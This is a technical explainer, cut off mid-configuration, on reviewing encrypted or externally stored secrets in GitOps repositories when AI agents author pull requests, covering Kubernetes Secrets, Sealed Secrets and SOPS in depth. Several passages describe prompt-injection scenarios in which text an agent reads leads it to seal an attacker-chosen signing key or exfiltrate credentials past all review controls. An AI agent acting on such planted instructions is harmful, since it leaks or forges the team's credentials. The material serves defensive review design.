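# Reviewing encrypted and externally stored secrets in configuration repositories when AI agents propose the changes

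## How configuration repositories are reviewed, and why secrets are different

In GitOps, a team describes in a Git repository what its system should look like, including which programs run, how many copies of each, and their settings and network rules. Software then changes the running system until it matches the files. Git is the version-control program most developers use for source code, and it records every edit with the submitter's name. Such a repository is called declarative because its files describe the result and leave the steps to software. To change a production server, someone edits a file and a colleague reviews the edit before the software applies it, so nobody needs to log in to the server.

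Passwords, tokens and keys are hard to review this way, because a reviewer should see what is changing but as few people as possible should see a secret. Teams either encrypt the secret in the repository or store it elsewhere and commit only its name. Either way, the reviewer usually approves the change without seeing the secret itself, which is the most important part. Teams could tolerate this, or were at least used to it, when a known colleague had made the change, but it is harder to defend when the author is an agent, an AI system that edits the repository and proposes changes with some autonomy.

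### From an edit to the running system

To change a configuration, a person or an agent first edits a file on a branch, a working copy of the repository's main line. The author then opens a pull request, a page on a hosting service such as GitHub that shows the old and new lines and asks to merge the change into the main line. A reviewer, who may be a person or an automated check, approves it. After the merge, a controller (a program in the cluster of servers) compares the files with the running system and updates the system to match them. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), a paper on agents that repair faulty configurations, says this process provides an audit trail, rollback and human approval. It also notes that some agent tools change the live cluster directly, which leaves no pull request to review.

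What an approval guarantees depends on the repository's settings. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository can be set to require a certain number of approvals, approval from the designated owner of the affected files, approval of the latest edits by someone other than the person who pushed them, or a cryptographic signature on every commit (a recorded set of edits). All of these settings are optional, and by default none applies to administrators. For changes made by GitHub's own agent, Copilot, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that the requester's approval does not count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve.

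That rule works only where GitHub can detect that an agent did the work. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, labelled 349,156 pull requests to infrastructure files from January 2025 to May 2026 and searched their commits for traces of agents, such as a co-author line or an agent's e-mail address. After excluding automation bots, they found such traces in 12.3% of the pull requests that looked human. The true share is probably higher, because this method counts an agent that leaves no trace as human. The sample covers Terraform, Ansible and three similar tools, but not Kubernetes files. The category for keys, secrets and certificates also did not meet the study's accuracy threshold, so the study does not establish how often agents change credentials.

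An approval also does not mean that a person read the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, so a team could exclude its credential files. Automated review was already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, in repositories that receive pull requests from both agents and people, agents alone reviewed 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that got any recorded review, and humans alone reviewed 8.08%. Some maintainers read changes without leaving a comment, so these figures understate human review by an unknown amount.

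Missing review now looks like the smaller problem. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found in data from June and July 2025 that 43.1% to 56.2% of agents' pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files merged without outside review, typically in about half an hour. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which covers all kinds of agent pull requests, puts the share without review at over 50% early in its observation period and roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of about 14%. Both studies use GitHub projects, and review in companies' private production repositories may be quite different.

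After the merge, there is often no further human step. Flux, a widely used controller, reconciles every five minutes by default, according to its *Core Concepts* documentation, and promptly reverts changes that someone makes to the cluster by hand. The software company Red Hat explains that Argo CD, another controller, reports differences between the files and the live system, and that administrators choose whether it corrects them automatically or waits for a manual command. With automatic correction, the pull request is a person's last chance to stop a bad change before it takes effect.

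### What the commit history settles

Alexis Richardson coined the word GitOps, and for some years it meant slightly different things to different vendors. OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, now defines it by four principles:

1. Declarative: the desired state of the system takes the form of a declaration.
2. Versioned and immutable: the storage keeps a complete history and lets nobody alter an old version.
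3. Pulled automatically: software agents fetch the declarations from the source on their own.
4. Continuously reconciled: software agents keep observing the actual system and try to apply the desired state.

("Software agents" here means controllers. The wording dates from 2021 and has nothing to do with AI.)

Automatic pulling and continuous reconciliation need only the newest version of the files, so a controller could do both from a folder with no history. Versioning, by contrast, depends on the history determining the system's state, because teams use it to restore an earlier system by returning to an earlier commit. It also depends on the declarative principle, since the history cannot restore anything the files leave out.

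*OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care* (Garfield and Rigby, 2021) gives the example of a file that asks for the "latest" build of a program. When the program changes, the file stays the same, and no earlier commit brings the earlier program back. The paper also counts credentials among the configuration data that a declaration often includes. A credential that the repository names but does not contain has the same weakness as the "latest" label, since someone can change its value without a commit.

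Committing the encrypted value only partly fixes this. A database password works only when the cluster and the database have the same value, and the repository controls only the cluster's copy. If a team replaces the password and later reverts the commit, the cluster gets the old password back while the database still accepts only the new one.

### Why a Kubernetes Secret cannot go into Git as it stands

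Kubernetes, the open-source system that most of these tools serve, delivers credentials to programs through an object called Secret. Kubernetes' *Secrets* describes it as an object for a small amount of sensitive data, such as a password, token or key. Its main field holds each value in base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary bytes into ordinary letters and digits so that they fit into a text file. The result looks scrambled, and people do mistake it for encryption. KubeDojo's *Secrets in GitOps*, an online course, prints a sample Secret for a payment service, and one command recovers the password:

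```
echo 'ZG8tbm90LXVzZS10aGlzLXBhc3N3b3Jk' | base64 --decode
```

The output is `do-not-use-this-password`. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the command, because it needs no key. According to the official Kubernetes good-practice guide, base64 adds no confidentiality over plain text, and checking such a file into a repository exposes the value to everyone who can read the file.

Deleting a file that contains a secret does not remove the secret from Git, because the repository's history and every clone keep the old version. Red Hat advises teams to treat any secret committed to Git in clear or easily reversible form as compromised and to revoke it immediately, even in a private repository.

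Keeping a secret's value out of Git does not fully protect it. By default, Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted in its own database. It runs programs in units called Pods and divides a cluster into named partitions called namespaces. According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone allowed to create Pods in a namespace can use that permission to read any Secret there, even if they can create Pods only indirectly, through a higher-level object such as a Deployment. A pull request can therefore expose a credential without touching a credential file, by adding a program that reads the credential and sends it elsewhere, and a reviewer who looks only at the files marked as secret will miss the change.

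### What encryption does and does not establish

These tools use three kinds of encryption. In symmetric encryption, one key both encrypts and decrypts, so everyone who can write a message can also read it. In public-key encryption, a public key encrypts and a private key decrypts, so the owner can share the public key freely. Envelope encryption combines the two. A program generates a random data key, encrypts all the values in a file with it symmetrically, and then encrypts the data key once for each intended reader. Adding a reader means adding one more encrypted copy of the data key, without changing the encrypted values. A reader's key can also be kept in a cloud key management service (KMS), which encrypts and decrypts on request without revealing the key.

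Confidentiality concerns who can read a value, integrity concerns whether anyone altered it, and authorship concerns who chose it. These three properties are easy to conflate when a value is called "secure because it is encrypted."

Encryption to a public key gives confidentiality. Modern schemes also include a check that makes decryption fail if someone tampers with the encrypted text, or ciphertext, which is a limited form of integrity. Neither protection stops anyone with the public key from encrypting a password of their choosing and replacing the old ciphertext with the new one. The controller will decrypt the replacement normally because it is valid ciphertext.

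Reviewers usually look to the commit for evidence of who wrote a secret. If a repository requires signed commits, a signature ties each one to a particular key and so, normally, to an account. This is decent evidence of who submitted the file but weaker evidence of who chose the password inside it, since a developer can commit a string that an agent generated, and an agent can commit under a developer's name, as Barrak and colleagues found in their sample. The committer's name is one of the few leads a reviewer has, but Red Hat lists its visibility as a drawback of keeping encrypted secrets in Git because it shows attackers whom to target.

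### A new password for "payments"

Suppose a company runs a service called "payments", which reads its database password from a Kubernetes Secret. An agent opens a pull request that replaces the password. The description says that the old one was due for replacement. With an encrypted value, the reviewer might see something like this, much shortened:

```
  name: db-creds
  namespace: payments
- password: AgBx7Qm...
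+ password: AgCk2Lw...
```

The name and namespace are legible. The line that changed is not. A careful reviewer would want to know five things before approving it.

- Is this the right credential? The agent may have encrypted the password of the test database, or an empty string. Kubernetes offers little protection here: an ordinary Secret accepts arbitrary data, and even for the built-in type that holds web certificates, Kubernetes does not validate the values. The first sign of a mistake may be that "payments" cannot connect.
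- Does it carry the right privileges? A password belongs to a database account, and the ciphertext looks much the same whether that account can only read one table or can delete everything.
- Who chose it? It could be the output of a random generator, something the agent made up, or a string that an outsider planted in a text that the agent read.
- Who else knows it? Encryption limits who can learn the value from the repository. It does nothing about people, logs or agent sessions that held the value before anyone encrypted it.
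- Where will it be usable? The answer depends on the cluster and namespace that receive the Secret, on the programs that run there, and on where the database accepts connections from.

The reviewer can find much of the answer in the readable text only for the last of these questions, and even then the text doesn't include the database's side.

The existing tools handle this gap differently, and their makers disagree on the main distinction between approaches. Red Hat separates storing encrypted values in Git from storing references to values kept elsewhere. Argo CD's *Secret Management* distinguishes approaches by where the value enters the configuration. It strongly recommends filling in secrets on the destination cluster, because Argo CD caches the files it generates in plaintext, which would expose any secrets already in them.

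Most views on how to review secrets fall into four groups. The first is that a team should encrypt each value so that only the cluster can decrypt it, as the tool Sealed Secrets does, and accept that no reviewer will read it. The second is that a team should encrypt values for chosen people as well as for machines, which the tool SOPS makes practical, so that a reviewer with a key can compare the old password with the new. Supporters of External Secrets Operator prefer to keep every value in a separate secret store and commit only a reference to it. The fourth view is that agents should never have access to credential values, so an agent may ask for a new "payments" password, but another system generates and delivers it.

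## The case for encryption that only the cluster can undo

In Sealed Secrets, an open-source tool, a command-line program called `kubeseal` encrypts a value on the author's machine, and a controller in the cluster decrypts it and creates an ordinary Kubernetes Secret. Bitnami's *"Sealed Secrets" for Kubernetes*, the project's README, describes the encrypted file as a "write only" device. Anyone can encrypt a value, but only the controller can recover it from the file, so even the person who sealed it cannot.

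The case for Sealed Secrets is that developers' laptops, the Git host, the build server and an agent's session can all handle the encrypted file without needing a key that decrypts it. The design also fits Argo CD's advice to fill in secrets on the destination cluster. Cloudfleet, a vendor, makes a more practical argument in *Store Kubernetes secrets in Git with Sealed Secrets* that a team with a dozen passwords may not want to run a separate secret store for them.

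### How a password becomes a sealed value

When the controller first starts, it generates an RSA key pair, which is 4,096 bits long by default according to the Sealed Secrets cryptography notes. It publishes the public key in the sealing certificate and stores the sealing private key as a Secret in the cluster. `kubeseal` needs only the certificate. For each value it takes these steps:

1. It generates a random 32-byte session key, which it uses once.
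2. It encrypts the value under the session key with AES-256-GCM, a symmetric cipher. The output is as long as the value plus a 16-byte tag, which lets the controller detect tampering.
3. It encrypts the session key to the certificate with RSA-OAEP, a public-key method, and feeds in a label built from the Secret's namespace and name.
4. It joins a two-byte number (the length of the encrypted session key), the encrypted session key and the encrypted value, and writes the result in base64.

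This is envelope encryption that only the controller can decrypt. The controller uses the two-byte number to split the data, decrypts the session key, and then uses that key to decrypt the value.

The label ties an encrypted value to a namespace and secret name. RSA-OAEP mixes a hash of the label into the data before encrypting it, and decryption works only if the controller supplies the same label, which it builds from the namespace and name in the file it receives. If someone copies the sealed password of `db-creds` into a file that specifies another secret name, the labels differ and decryption fails. The cryptography notes describe the label as the namespace and name joined together. In *aes-gcm-rsa-oaep*, a compatible Python implementation, the example label has a slash between them. Without the slash, a secret `rolldb` in the namespace `pay` and a secret `db` in the namespace `payroll`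 would have the same label.

The stored size follows from the steps. RSA output is as long as the RSA key, so 4,096 bits give 512 bytes, and a 32-byte password takes up

2 + 512 + 32 + 16 = 562 bytes,

which base64 turns into 752 characters.

The source code gives the same result. In a copy of the sealing function that the GitHub user revolunet (2020) posted, the program writes the length in two bytes, then the RSA ciphertext, then the output of AES-GCM. The project's Sealed Secrets package documentation lists the parts in the same order. AES-GCM takes a nonce as well as a key. The nonce must never repeat under the same key, and many programs store its 12 bytes next to the ciphertext. According to the cryptography notes, Sealed Secrets uses no nonce, but the code has one that is all zeros. This is safe because each session key encrypts only one value. The program doesn't store the zeros,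 so the total stays at 562 bytes.

A reviewer can check the start of the layout by eye. Every value sealed with a 4,096-bit key begins with the number 512, stored as the bytes 02 and 00, which base64 writes as `Ag` followed by a letter from A to D. The README's sample value, for example, begins with `AgBy`. If an agent mistakenly pastes in a password that is only base64-encoded, the line will almost certainly begin differently and will usually be far too short.

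The format hides a value's content but not its exact length, which anyone can find by decoding the base64 and subtracting 530 bytes. Knowing the length hardly helps an attacker guess a password of 32 random characters, but it narrows the search for a short PIN. It also lets a reviewer rule out an empty password without any key, because an empty value comes to exactly 530 bytes. A stray line break at the end of a password, a common mistake, makes a 32-byte value 33 bytes long. The sealed text still has 752 characters but ends in one equals sign instead of two, a difference that a script will catch but a person will probably miss.

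A reviewer learns much less from comparing an old ciphertext with a new one. `kubeseal` uses a new session key each time it seals a secret, so the same password produces a different string every time. A changed line is therefore not evidence that the password changed.

### Where a sealed value can be used

The label exists to stop people from reading secrets by moving them. Suppose a developer may read Secrets in the namespace `test` but not in `payments`. Without the label, the developer could copy the sealed `payments` password from the repository into a file for `test`, wait for the controller to decrypt it, and read the resulting Secret. Kubernetes permissions can also limit a user to reading one named Secret within a namespace. Without the label, that user could read another secret by giving its sealed file the name of the readable one.

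Authors can relax this protection by choosing a wider scope, which shortens the label:

| Scope | Label | What can change without breaking decryption |
|---|---|---|
| strict (default) | namespace and name | neither |
| namespace-wide | namespace | the name |
| cluster-wide | empty | the name and the namespace |

The wider scopes are for secrets whose final name or namespace the author cannot know in advance, for instance because a build tool appends a hash of the contents to the name. The author sets the scope with a `kubeseal` option or an annotation, a short note in the file's metadata. A wider scope needs its annotation in the sealed file too, where a reviewer can read it. NIST's *CVE-2026-22728 Detail* describes a flaw that let an attacker widen the scope of someone else's sealed value. Bitnami (2026) fixed the flaw in version 0.36.0.

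No label includes the name of the entry inside the Secret, so an author can rename an entry without sealing its value again, which is convenient when a program expects a different name. But suppose one Secret holds two complete database logins, under `url` and `admin-url`. Someone who can't read either one could still copy the ciphertext of `admin-url` to the `url` line, and the controller would decrypt it without an error. The service would then connect with administrator rights. A reviewer can catch this by searching the file for the new string, since the copied ciphertext is identical to the original.

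A sealed file can also contain a plain-text template that sets the resulting Secret's other fields, such as its type, labels and annotations. In the README's example, the template gives the Secret the type for container-registry logins and adds a label that marks it as a username and password for Jenkins, a build server. A pull request that changes only the template, not the ciphertext, can therefore make an existing credential available to another program.

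The controller also evaluates functions in templates. Aikido (2025), a security company, reported that two of these functions could expose the controller's environment variables, including any secrets there, in versions 0.27.0 to 0.29.0.

When someone updates or deletes a SealedSecret in the cluster, the controller updates or deletes the Secret it created from it. If a Secret of the same name already exists from another source, the controller can't take it over until an administrator marks it with an annotation. This gives some protection against a pull request that would replace a credential the team manages elsewhere.

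### Why old sealing keys keep working

By default, the controller generates a new sealing key pair every 30 days. Authors who fetch the certificate from the cluster get the newest one. The controller keeps all the old private keys and can decrypt with any of them, because the repository still contains values that authors sealed with earlier keys. Bitnami compares a sealing key to a key for encrypted e-mail, where deleting a stolen key stops the owner from reading old messages but doesn't stop the thief.

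Old ciphertext stays usable for the same reason. Someone can restore last year's sealed password from the Git history without knowing the password, and the controller will accept it. The reviewer can detect this by searching the history, because the restored string is identical to the old one.

In theory, renewal limits the damage from a stolen key, because each private key opens only the values sealed with its certificate, normally a month's worth. But some authors use a saved copy of the certificate and may keep using it for much longer, since certificates are valid for ten years. The controller also keeps all its keys in one namespace, so a thief who can read one can probably read the rest. Anyone with an exported backup of the keys can decrypt the files outside the cluster, but a team without a backup may have to replace every password if it loses the cluster.

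To retire an old key, a team first re-encrypts its values. The author runs `kubeseal --re-encrypt`, the controller decrypts the file inside the cluster and returns it sealed with the newest key, and the author commits the result without seeing the value. In September 2026, Bitnami (2026) released version 0.40.0 with a security fix to stop the re-encryption service "acting as a decryption oracle", which means helping someone who submits ciphertext learn the plaintext. The changelog entry doesn't explain how much an attacker could learn, but a team that relies on the write-only property has good reason to install the update.

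Re-encrypting a password does not replace changing it, because anyone with the old private key can still decrypt the earlier version in the Git history. After a private key leaks, Bitnami advises teams to renew the sealing key first, then change the passwords at their source and seal the new ones. If teams sealed the new passwords before renewing the key, the attacker could decrypt those from Git too.

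A pull request that re-encrypts many secrets is hard to review because every ciphertext changes, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether the agent also replaced one of the passwords. If a value's length changed, the value changed, but a value of the same length could also have been replaced. A team that wants more certainty can have a trusted person or build job run the re-encryption instead of the agent.

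Git's permanence also makes future attacks on RSA a concern. According to the cryptography notes, a capable quantum computer could easily break RSA-OAEP, so someone could copy a public repository today and decrypt its secrets years later. The project wants to replace RSA once a standard and a suitable software library exist. Two of the candidates in the notes, LMS and XMSS, are signature schemes and cannot encrypt a session key. The risk hardly matters for a password that a team changes every few months, but for a credential that stays in use for decades, it is a reason to doubt Bitnami's claim that a sealed file is safe in a public repository.

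### The "payments" change under Sealed Secrets

With Sealed Secrets, the agent's pull request for the new "payments" password looks like this, with the ciphertext shortened:

```
  apiVersion: bitnami.com/v1alpha1
  kind: SealedSecret
  metadata:
    name: db-creds
    namespace: payments
  spec:
    encryptedData:
-     password: AgBx7Qm...
+     password: AgCk2Lw...
    template:
      type: Opaque
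```

To propose the change, the agent needed only the public certificate and the new password. It did not need access to the cluster, and it could not read the old password or any other password in the repository. Even if the file held ten entries, the agent could replace one with `kubeseal --merge-into` without seeing the plaintext of the other nine. The best argument for using the tool with agents is that an attacker who takes over the agent, for example through an instruction planted in text it reads, can propose bad values but cannot learn existing secrets from the repository.

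That protection covers only the repository. An agent that seals a password has the unencrypted value at that moment, and the value may remain in the session's transcript. The README's usage example first writes an ordinary Secret, with the value in base64, to a local file called `mysecret.json`. An agent that copies the example and then commits the whole folder will publish the password. An experimental "raw" mode of `kubeseal` avoids the intermediate file. The agent can still propose a program that reads the decrypted Secret in the cluster.

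The certificate is public, but it still needs protection against substitution. `kubeseal` accepts a certificate from a file, a web address or an environment variable, so an attacker who can change that setting can substitute their own. The agent would then seal the new password with the attacker's certificate. The controller would fail to decrypt it and the team would eventually notice, but by then anyone with the attacker's private key and access to the pull request could have read the password.

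A reviewer can learn a fair amount from the readable part of the diff. The value is for `db-creds` in `payments`. There is no scope annotation, so the scope is strict and the value will not decrypt anywhere else in the cluster. `kubeseal` encrypts each entry separately, so the diff also shows that only `password` changed; the original format, which Bitnami (2017) described, encrypted the whole Secret as one block. The reviewer can also work out the new password's length and use `kubeseal`'s validation command to check whether the controller can decrypt it.

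A human reviewer can't read the proposed value unless someone fetches the decrypted Secret from the cluster. The ciphertext also doesn't show who created it, since anyone with the certificate could have done so. Bitnami says in the README, "By design, this scheme does not authenticate the user."

How much harm a planted value can do depends on the kind of credential. A database checks the password it receives, so if an attacker invents a new one for "payments", the login fails. No second party checks the key that a service uses to sign its users' login tokens. The service will use whatever key is in the Secret, so an attacker who chose that key can forge tokens. If a planted storage token is valid but belongs to the attacker's account, "payments" will start sending its data there. Under Sealed Secrets, the diff for each of these changes looks like the one above.

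### Whether repository controls can establish authorship

Bitnami did not intend the encryption to establish who wrote a sealed file. In the README, it leaves that to a team's existing configuration workflow and the cluster's permissions, which together must ensure that only the intended sealed files reach the cluster. Bitnami also notes that plain Kubernetes likewise leaves a Secret's contents to whoever is allowed to create one.

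Defenders of the design can point to GitHub's repository settings. If the owners of the credential files must approve each change, and every commit needs a valid signature, a stranger with the certificate cannot get a ciphertext merged. The signature also covers the exact ciphertext, so nobody can swap the line afterwards without a new commit. The controller checks none of this and decrypts whatever sealed object arrives in the cluster, so the team also has to restrict who can create such objects directly. With those controls in place, the objection that anyone could have written the value mostly no longer applies to outsiders.

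This objection is stronger when the change comes from an agent, because the agent is an authorised author. If an attacker's text persuades the agent to use a particular signing key, the agent will seal that key and commit it with a valid signature, and every control will pass. The signature helps with the investigation afterwards, provided that the agent signs with its own key and not a developer's. For ordinary settings, a reviewer who reads the diff can catch a bad change by an authorised author, but when a value is sealed, the reviewer can check where it goes and not what it is.

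Defenders could answer that reading the secrets would not help reviewers much, because someone looking at 32 random characters can't tell whether they are correct or who else knows them. This is mostly true of random passwords, so the write-only design loses little there. It loses more when a person could understand the value. In a database address that contains a login, for example, a reviewer would spot the wrong server or an administrator's account. Teams can reduce that loss by encrypting only the password and leaving the address in readable configuration, though some programs require both in a single value.

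## The case for encrypted values that chosen people can read

SOPS (Secrets OPerationS) is a command-line program that encrypts the values in a configuration file and leaves their names readable. It lets the author choose who can decrypt the values, whereas Sealed Secrets lets only the cluster decrypt them. The author must include the cluster and can also include a reviewer, who can then check a database address for a wrong server or an administrator's account.

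Adrian Utrilla and Julien Vehent wrote SOPS at Mozilla, which launched it in 2015. In 2023 it became a Sandbox project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), and new maintainers took over. SOPS's *Security* preserves the original authors' reasoning, with a note that the current maintainers may not share it. Mozilla needed to deliver credentials to servers that other software created and destroyed automatically. It wanted to keep the credentials in Git, encrypted on every disk along the way, and decrypt them only on the target server. It also wanted to encrypt each entry separately, because Git can hardly merge two people's edits to a file that is one block of ciphertext.

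Encrypting each value separately also helps reviewers, since even someone without a key can see that `password` changed and `username` did not. Sealed Secrets now encrypts values separately too, so the main advantage of SOPS is that key holders can see the new value.

A team that uses SOPS can still give up the ability to read its encrypted values. Flux's *Manage Kubernetes secrets with SOPS* recommends that administrators back up the private key and consider deleting it from their own machine. If an encrypted file has no other recipients, only the cluster can then decrypt it in daily use, much as with Sealed Secrets.

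### How SOPS encrypts a file

The SOPS documentation describes envelope encryption with one data key per file:

1. SOPS generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the data key once for each recipient key (the documentation calls these "master keys") and stores the copies in a section of the file named `sops`. A recipient key can be a PGP key, a key in a KMS, or a key for age, a newer and simpler file-encryption tool that the maintainers prefer to PGP.
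3. It treats the file as a tree of names and values, and encrypts each value with AES-256-GCM under the data key, using a new random initialization vector of 256 bits.
4. It computes a message authentication code (MAC) over the values, encrypts the code with the data key and stores it in the `sops` section.

To read the file, a recipient decrypts one copy of the data key and uses it to decrypt all the values.

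The initialization vector in SOPS does the same job as the nonce in Sealed Secrets. SOPS encrypts many values with one data key, so it needs a different vector for each value and stores that vector next to the ciphertext. Like Sealed Secrets, SOPS reveals the length of a password.

By default, SOPS encrypts every value in the file. A Kubernetes Secret needs its name and namespace in clear text, so teams usually give SOPS a pattern, `^(data|stringData)$`, that limits encryption to the two fields that hold the credentials.

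SOPS also binds each value to its place in the file. It joins the names that lead to the value into a path, such as `stringData:password:`, and passes the path to the cipher as additional authenticated data. The cipher doesn't encrypt this data, but decryption fails unless the same data is supplied. SOPS can't decrypt the ciphertext of `admin-url` if someone copies it to the `url` line, a change that works in Sealed Secrets. It also can't decrypt a value copied from another SOPS file, because each file has its own data key.

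Items in a list are an exception because they all have the same path. Someone without a key could swap two encrypted items and each would still decrypt, so SOPS needs the MAC to detect the swap.

### What the MAC covers

GitHub's *sops.go*, the program's central source file as of June 2024, contains the calculation. SOPS feeds the plaintext values v₁ to vₙ, in the order of the file, into SHA-512, a hash function that turns any input into a 512-bit fingerprint:

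MAC = SHA-512(v₁ ‖ v₂ ‖ … ‖ vₙ)

The sign ‖ means "followed by". The hash has no secret input, so encrypting it with the data key is what protects it. Someone without the data key can delete an entry or restore one old password from the Git history, but can't produce an encrypted MAC that matches the result. Restoring the whole old file passes the MAC check, because the file includes its old MAC.

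Reordering the fields in an encrypted file can break decryption even when nothing else changes. A user reported on GitHub that decryption failed with a MAC mismatch after they applied an encrypted file to a cluster and fetched it back, because Kubernetes had sorted the fields alphabetically.

According to a comment at the top of the source file, the MAC covers names as well as values, but the code hashes only values. This hardly matters for encrypted values, because the path protects their names, but the names of plain fields have no such protection. In a file with the lines `name: db-creds` and `namespace: payments`, someone without a key could swap the words `name` and `namespace`, and the MAC would still match. A reviewer would easily see this in the diff, but a team can't rely on SOPS to catch it.

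The MAC doesn't cover comments either. SOPS normally encrypts them, but if it can't decrypt one, it treats the comment as plaintext, logs a warning and keeps the text. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore add a comment such as "approved by security" that will look like all the others in the decrypted version.

By default, SOPS includes the values of unencrypted fields in its hash. If someone changes `namespace: payments` to `namespace: test` in a text editor, `sops decrypt` reports a mismatch. This is inconvenient for a team that wants to edit labels by hand, or wants an agent to edit them without a key. Such a team can set `mac_only_encrypted`, which leaves unencrypted values out of the hash.

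The option weakens the protection considerably, because it lets a developer move an encrypted `payments` password to `test` and read it there. The label in Sealed Secrets prevents this attack. SOPS does stop people from switching the option on without a key. When the option is on, SOPS hashes a fixed 32-byte constant before the values, so a MAC from the default mode won't match.

Even the default mode protects a cluster only if the controller compares the two codes. The decryption function in the source file returns the computed MAC and leaves the comparison to the calling program. Flux, which has built-in support for SOPS, applies a team's patches (small changes to a file for a particular environment) before decrypting the file. A patch to a plain value would invalidate a MAC that covers all values, so a controller that enforced the check would reject the patched Secret. A team can test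 whether its own controller enforces the check by editing a label by hand in a test cluster.

### Who can make a valid file

A matching MAC is evidence that the encrypted values belong together and that whoever produced them had the data key. It does not identify the author, because every recipient can get the data key and compute a valid MAC. If the cluster, four reviewers and an agent can all read a file, any of them could have written the new password.

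Someone creating a new file doesn't need to be a recipient. An age recipient key is public, and Flux suggests committing the cluster's public PGP key to the repository so that team members can encrypt new files. Anyone with the public key can generate a data key, encrypt a password they chose and compute the MAC. As with Sealed Secrets, the controller will accept the result, and the team has to rely on repository controls to establish who submitted it.

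An agent with only the public keys can't replace `password` in an existing file and keep the other entries, because it can't recover the data key. It has to recreate the whole file and supply every value, whereas `kubeseal --merge-into` can replace one sealed entry and leave the rest unchanged. A team that wants to keep private keys away from its agents should therefore put each credential in a separate file.

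The diff hints at which of these happened. If the author made a new file, the recipients' copies of the data key and all the ciphertexts change. If only one ciphertext and the MAC change, and the file still decrypts, the author had the existing data key. In that case, the author is a person or program that could read the file at some point, possibly a former recipient if the data key is old.

A KMS can restrict who creates encrypted files, because each encryption is a request that needs permission. Flux (2026) gives an example with OpenBao, an open-source encryption service. The controller's policy lets it decrypt with the key named `sops` but not encrypt, and a developer or build job needs a separate permission to encrypt with that key. Someone who knows only the key's name can't produce a data key that the controller will accept. The service can also log each request.

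The KMS protects only the data key, though. An identity with only decrypt permission in the KMS can still change the values in an existing file. It can recover the file's data key, use it to encrypt a different password and compute a matching MAC, without needing the KMS to encrypt anything.

Two common setups also weaken the restriction. The sample policy for Amazon's KMS in the SOPS documentation gives one role permission to both encrypt and decrypt, so a team has to separate those permissions itself. If the controller also has an age or PGP private key, an outsider can encrypt values with the matching public key without using the KMS.

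### Choosing and changing the readers

Authors rarely type recipient keys by hand. They put them in a file called `.sops.yaml`, which might look like this for "payments" (with the keys shortened):

```
creation_rules:
  - path_regex: payments/.*\.yaml$
    encrypted_regex: ^(data|stringData)$
    age:
      - age1cluster...
      - age1alice...
      - age1bob...
```

When someone creates a file whose path matches `path_regex`, SOPS encrypts it for the cluster, Alice and Bob. If several rules match, SOPS applies the first. It looks for the configuration in the current working directory and then in the directories above, not in the new file's own directory. An agent that runs the command from the wrong directory may therefore encrypt a production password for the wrong people.

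The recipients in `.sops.yaml` are defaults that SOPS doesn't enforce. The author can override them on the command line or in environment variables, and an existing file keeps its own list until someone updates it. A reviewer should therefore compare the recipients in the encrypted file with those in `.sops.yaml`, which an automated policy check can also do. Even if the list is correct, other people may know the password, because whoever created the file had the data key and could have given it to anyone.

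The README for SOPS 3.12.2 (SOPS, 2026), published in March, lists three ways to change recipients and recommends the `updatekeys` command. Whoever makes the change edits `.sops.yaml` and runs `sops updatekeys` on each file. SOPS shows which keys it will add or remove, asks for confirmation unless run with `-y`, and encrypts the data key for the new list of recipients. It has to decrypt the data key first, so an agent that adds a reviewer to a file must be able to read the file.

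`updatekeys` keeps the same data key, which is easy to overlook when someone leaves the team. Suppose Bob leaves, a colleague removes his key with `updatekeys`, and the team then changes the database password. Bob can still decrypt the data key from an earlier commit in his clone of the repository. If he can also see the latest version of the file, he can use that data key to decrypt the new password.

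The `rotate` command prevents this by generating a new data key and encrypting every value again. Neither command changes the credentials themselves.

| Action | What it replaces | What Bob can still read |
|---|---|---|
| `sops updatekeys` | the recipients' copies of the data key | old values, and new ones under the same data key |
| `sops rotate`, after `updatekeys` | the data key and all ciphertexts | values in old commits, which may still work |
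| a new password at the database, after both | the password | only passwords that no longer work |

The documentation gives an order for these steps after someone's key leaks:

1. Remove the leaked key from `.sops.yaml`.
2. Run `sops updatekeys` on every affected file.
3. Run `sops rotate --in-place` on the same files.
4. Commit and push the result.
5. Only then replace the passwords and tokens inside the files.

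If a team rotated the data key before updating the recipients, SOPS would encrypt the new data key for the leaked key as well, and `updatekeys` would then delete that copy. According to a footnote in the documentation, this order matters only if someone commits the file between the two commands, or if the leaked key belongs to a cloud provider that is itself compromised and stores the data key it receives. Changing the passwords last matters more because, as after a leak in Sealed Secrets, the attacker could read any new password added earlier.

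None of these steps changes the old commits, which still contain the old ciphertext and a copy of the data key for each recipient at the time. Removing a recipient therefore limits only what they can read in the future, so the team has to change every credential they could read before.

### Requiring more than one key

By default, SOPS lets any one recipient key decrypt a file. Key groups let a team require keys from several groups instead. SOPS splits the data key into one fragment per group and encrypts each fragment for all the keys in its group. Decryption requires every fragment unless the team sets a lower threshold.

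The method is Shamir's secret sharing. For a threshold of two, it hides the secret s in a straight line with a random slope r, f(x) = s + r·x, and gives each group one point on the line. Any two groups can combine their points to find the line and recover s, but one group alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

A small example shows how this works with three groups. Take s = 7 and a random r = 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The fragments are then:

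- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

Someone with f(1) and f(3) knows that the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5 over two steps, which is the same as 6 when counting remainders after division by 11. Each step is therefore 3, and s = 10 − 3 = 7. Someone with only f(1) = 10 learns nothing about s, because every s from 0 to 10 fits some choice of r. SOPS does the same with the bytes of the data key.

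The benefit can be large. If three separately stored keys each had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 3%, but the chance that two or more did would be about 0.03%.

A controller has to decrypt the "payments" password without human help, however, so it needs enough fragments of its own. One way is to give it keys in two of the groups:

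```
shamir_threshold: 2
key_groups:
  - age: [age1cluster-a..., age1alice...]
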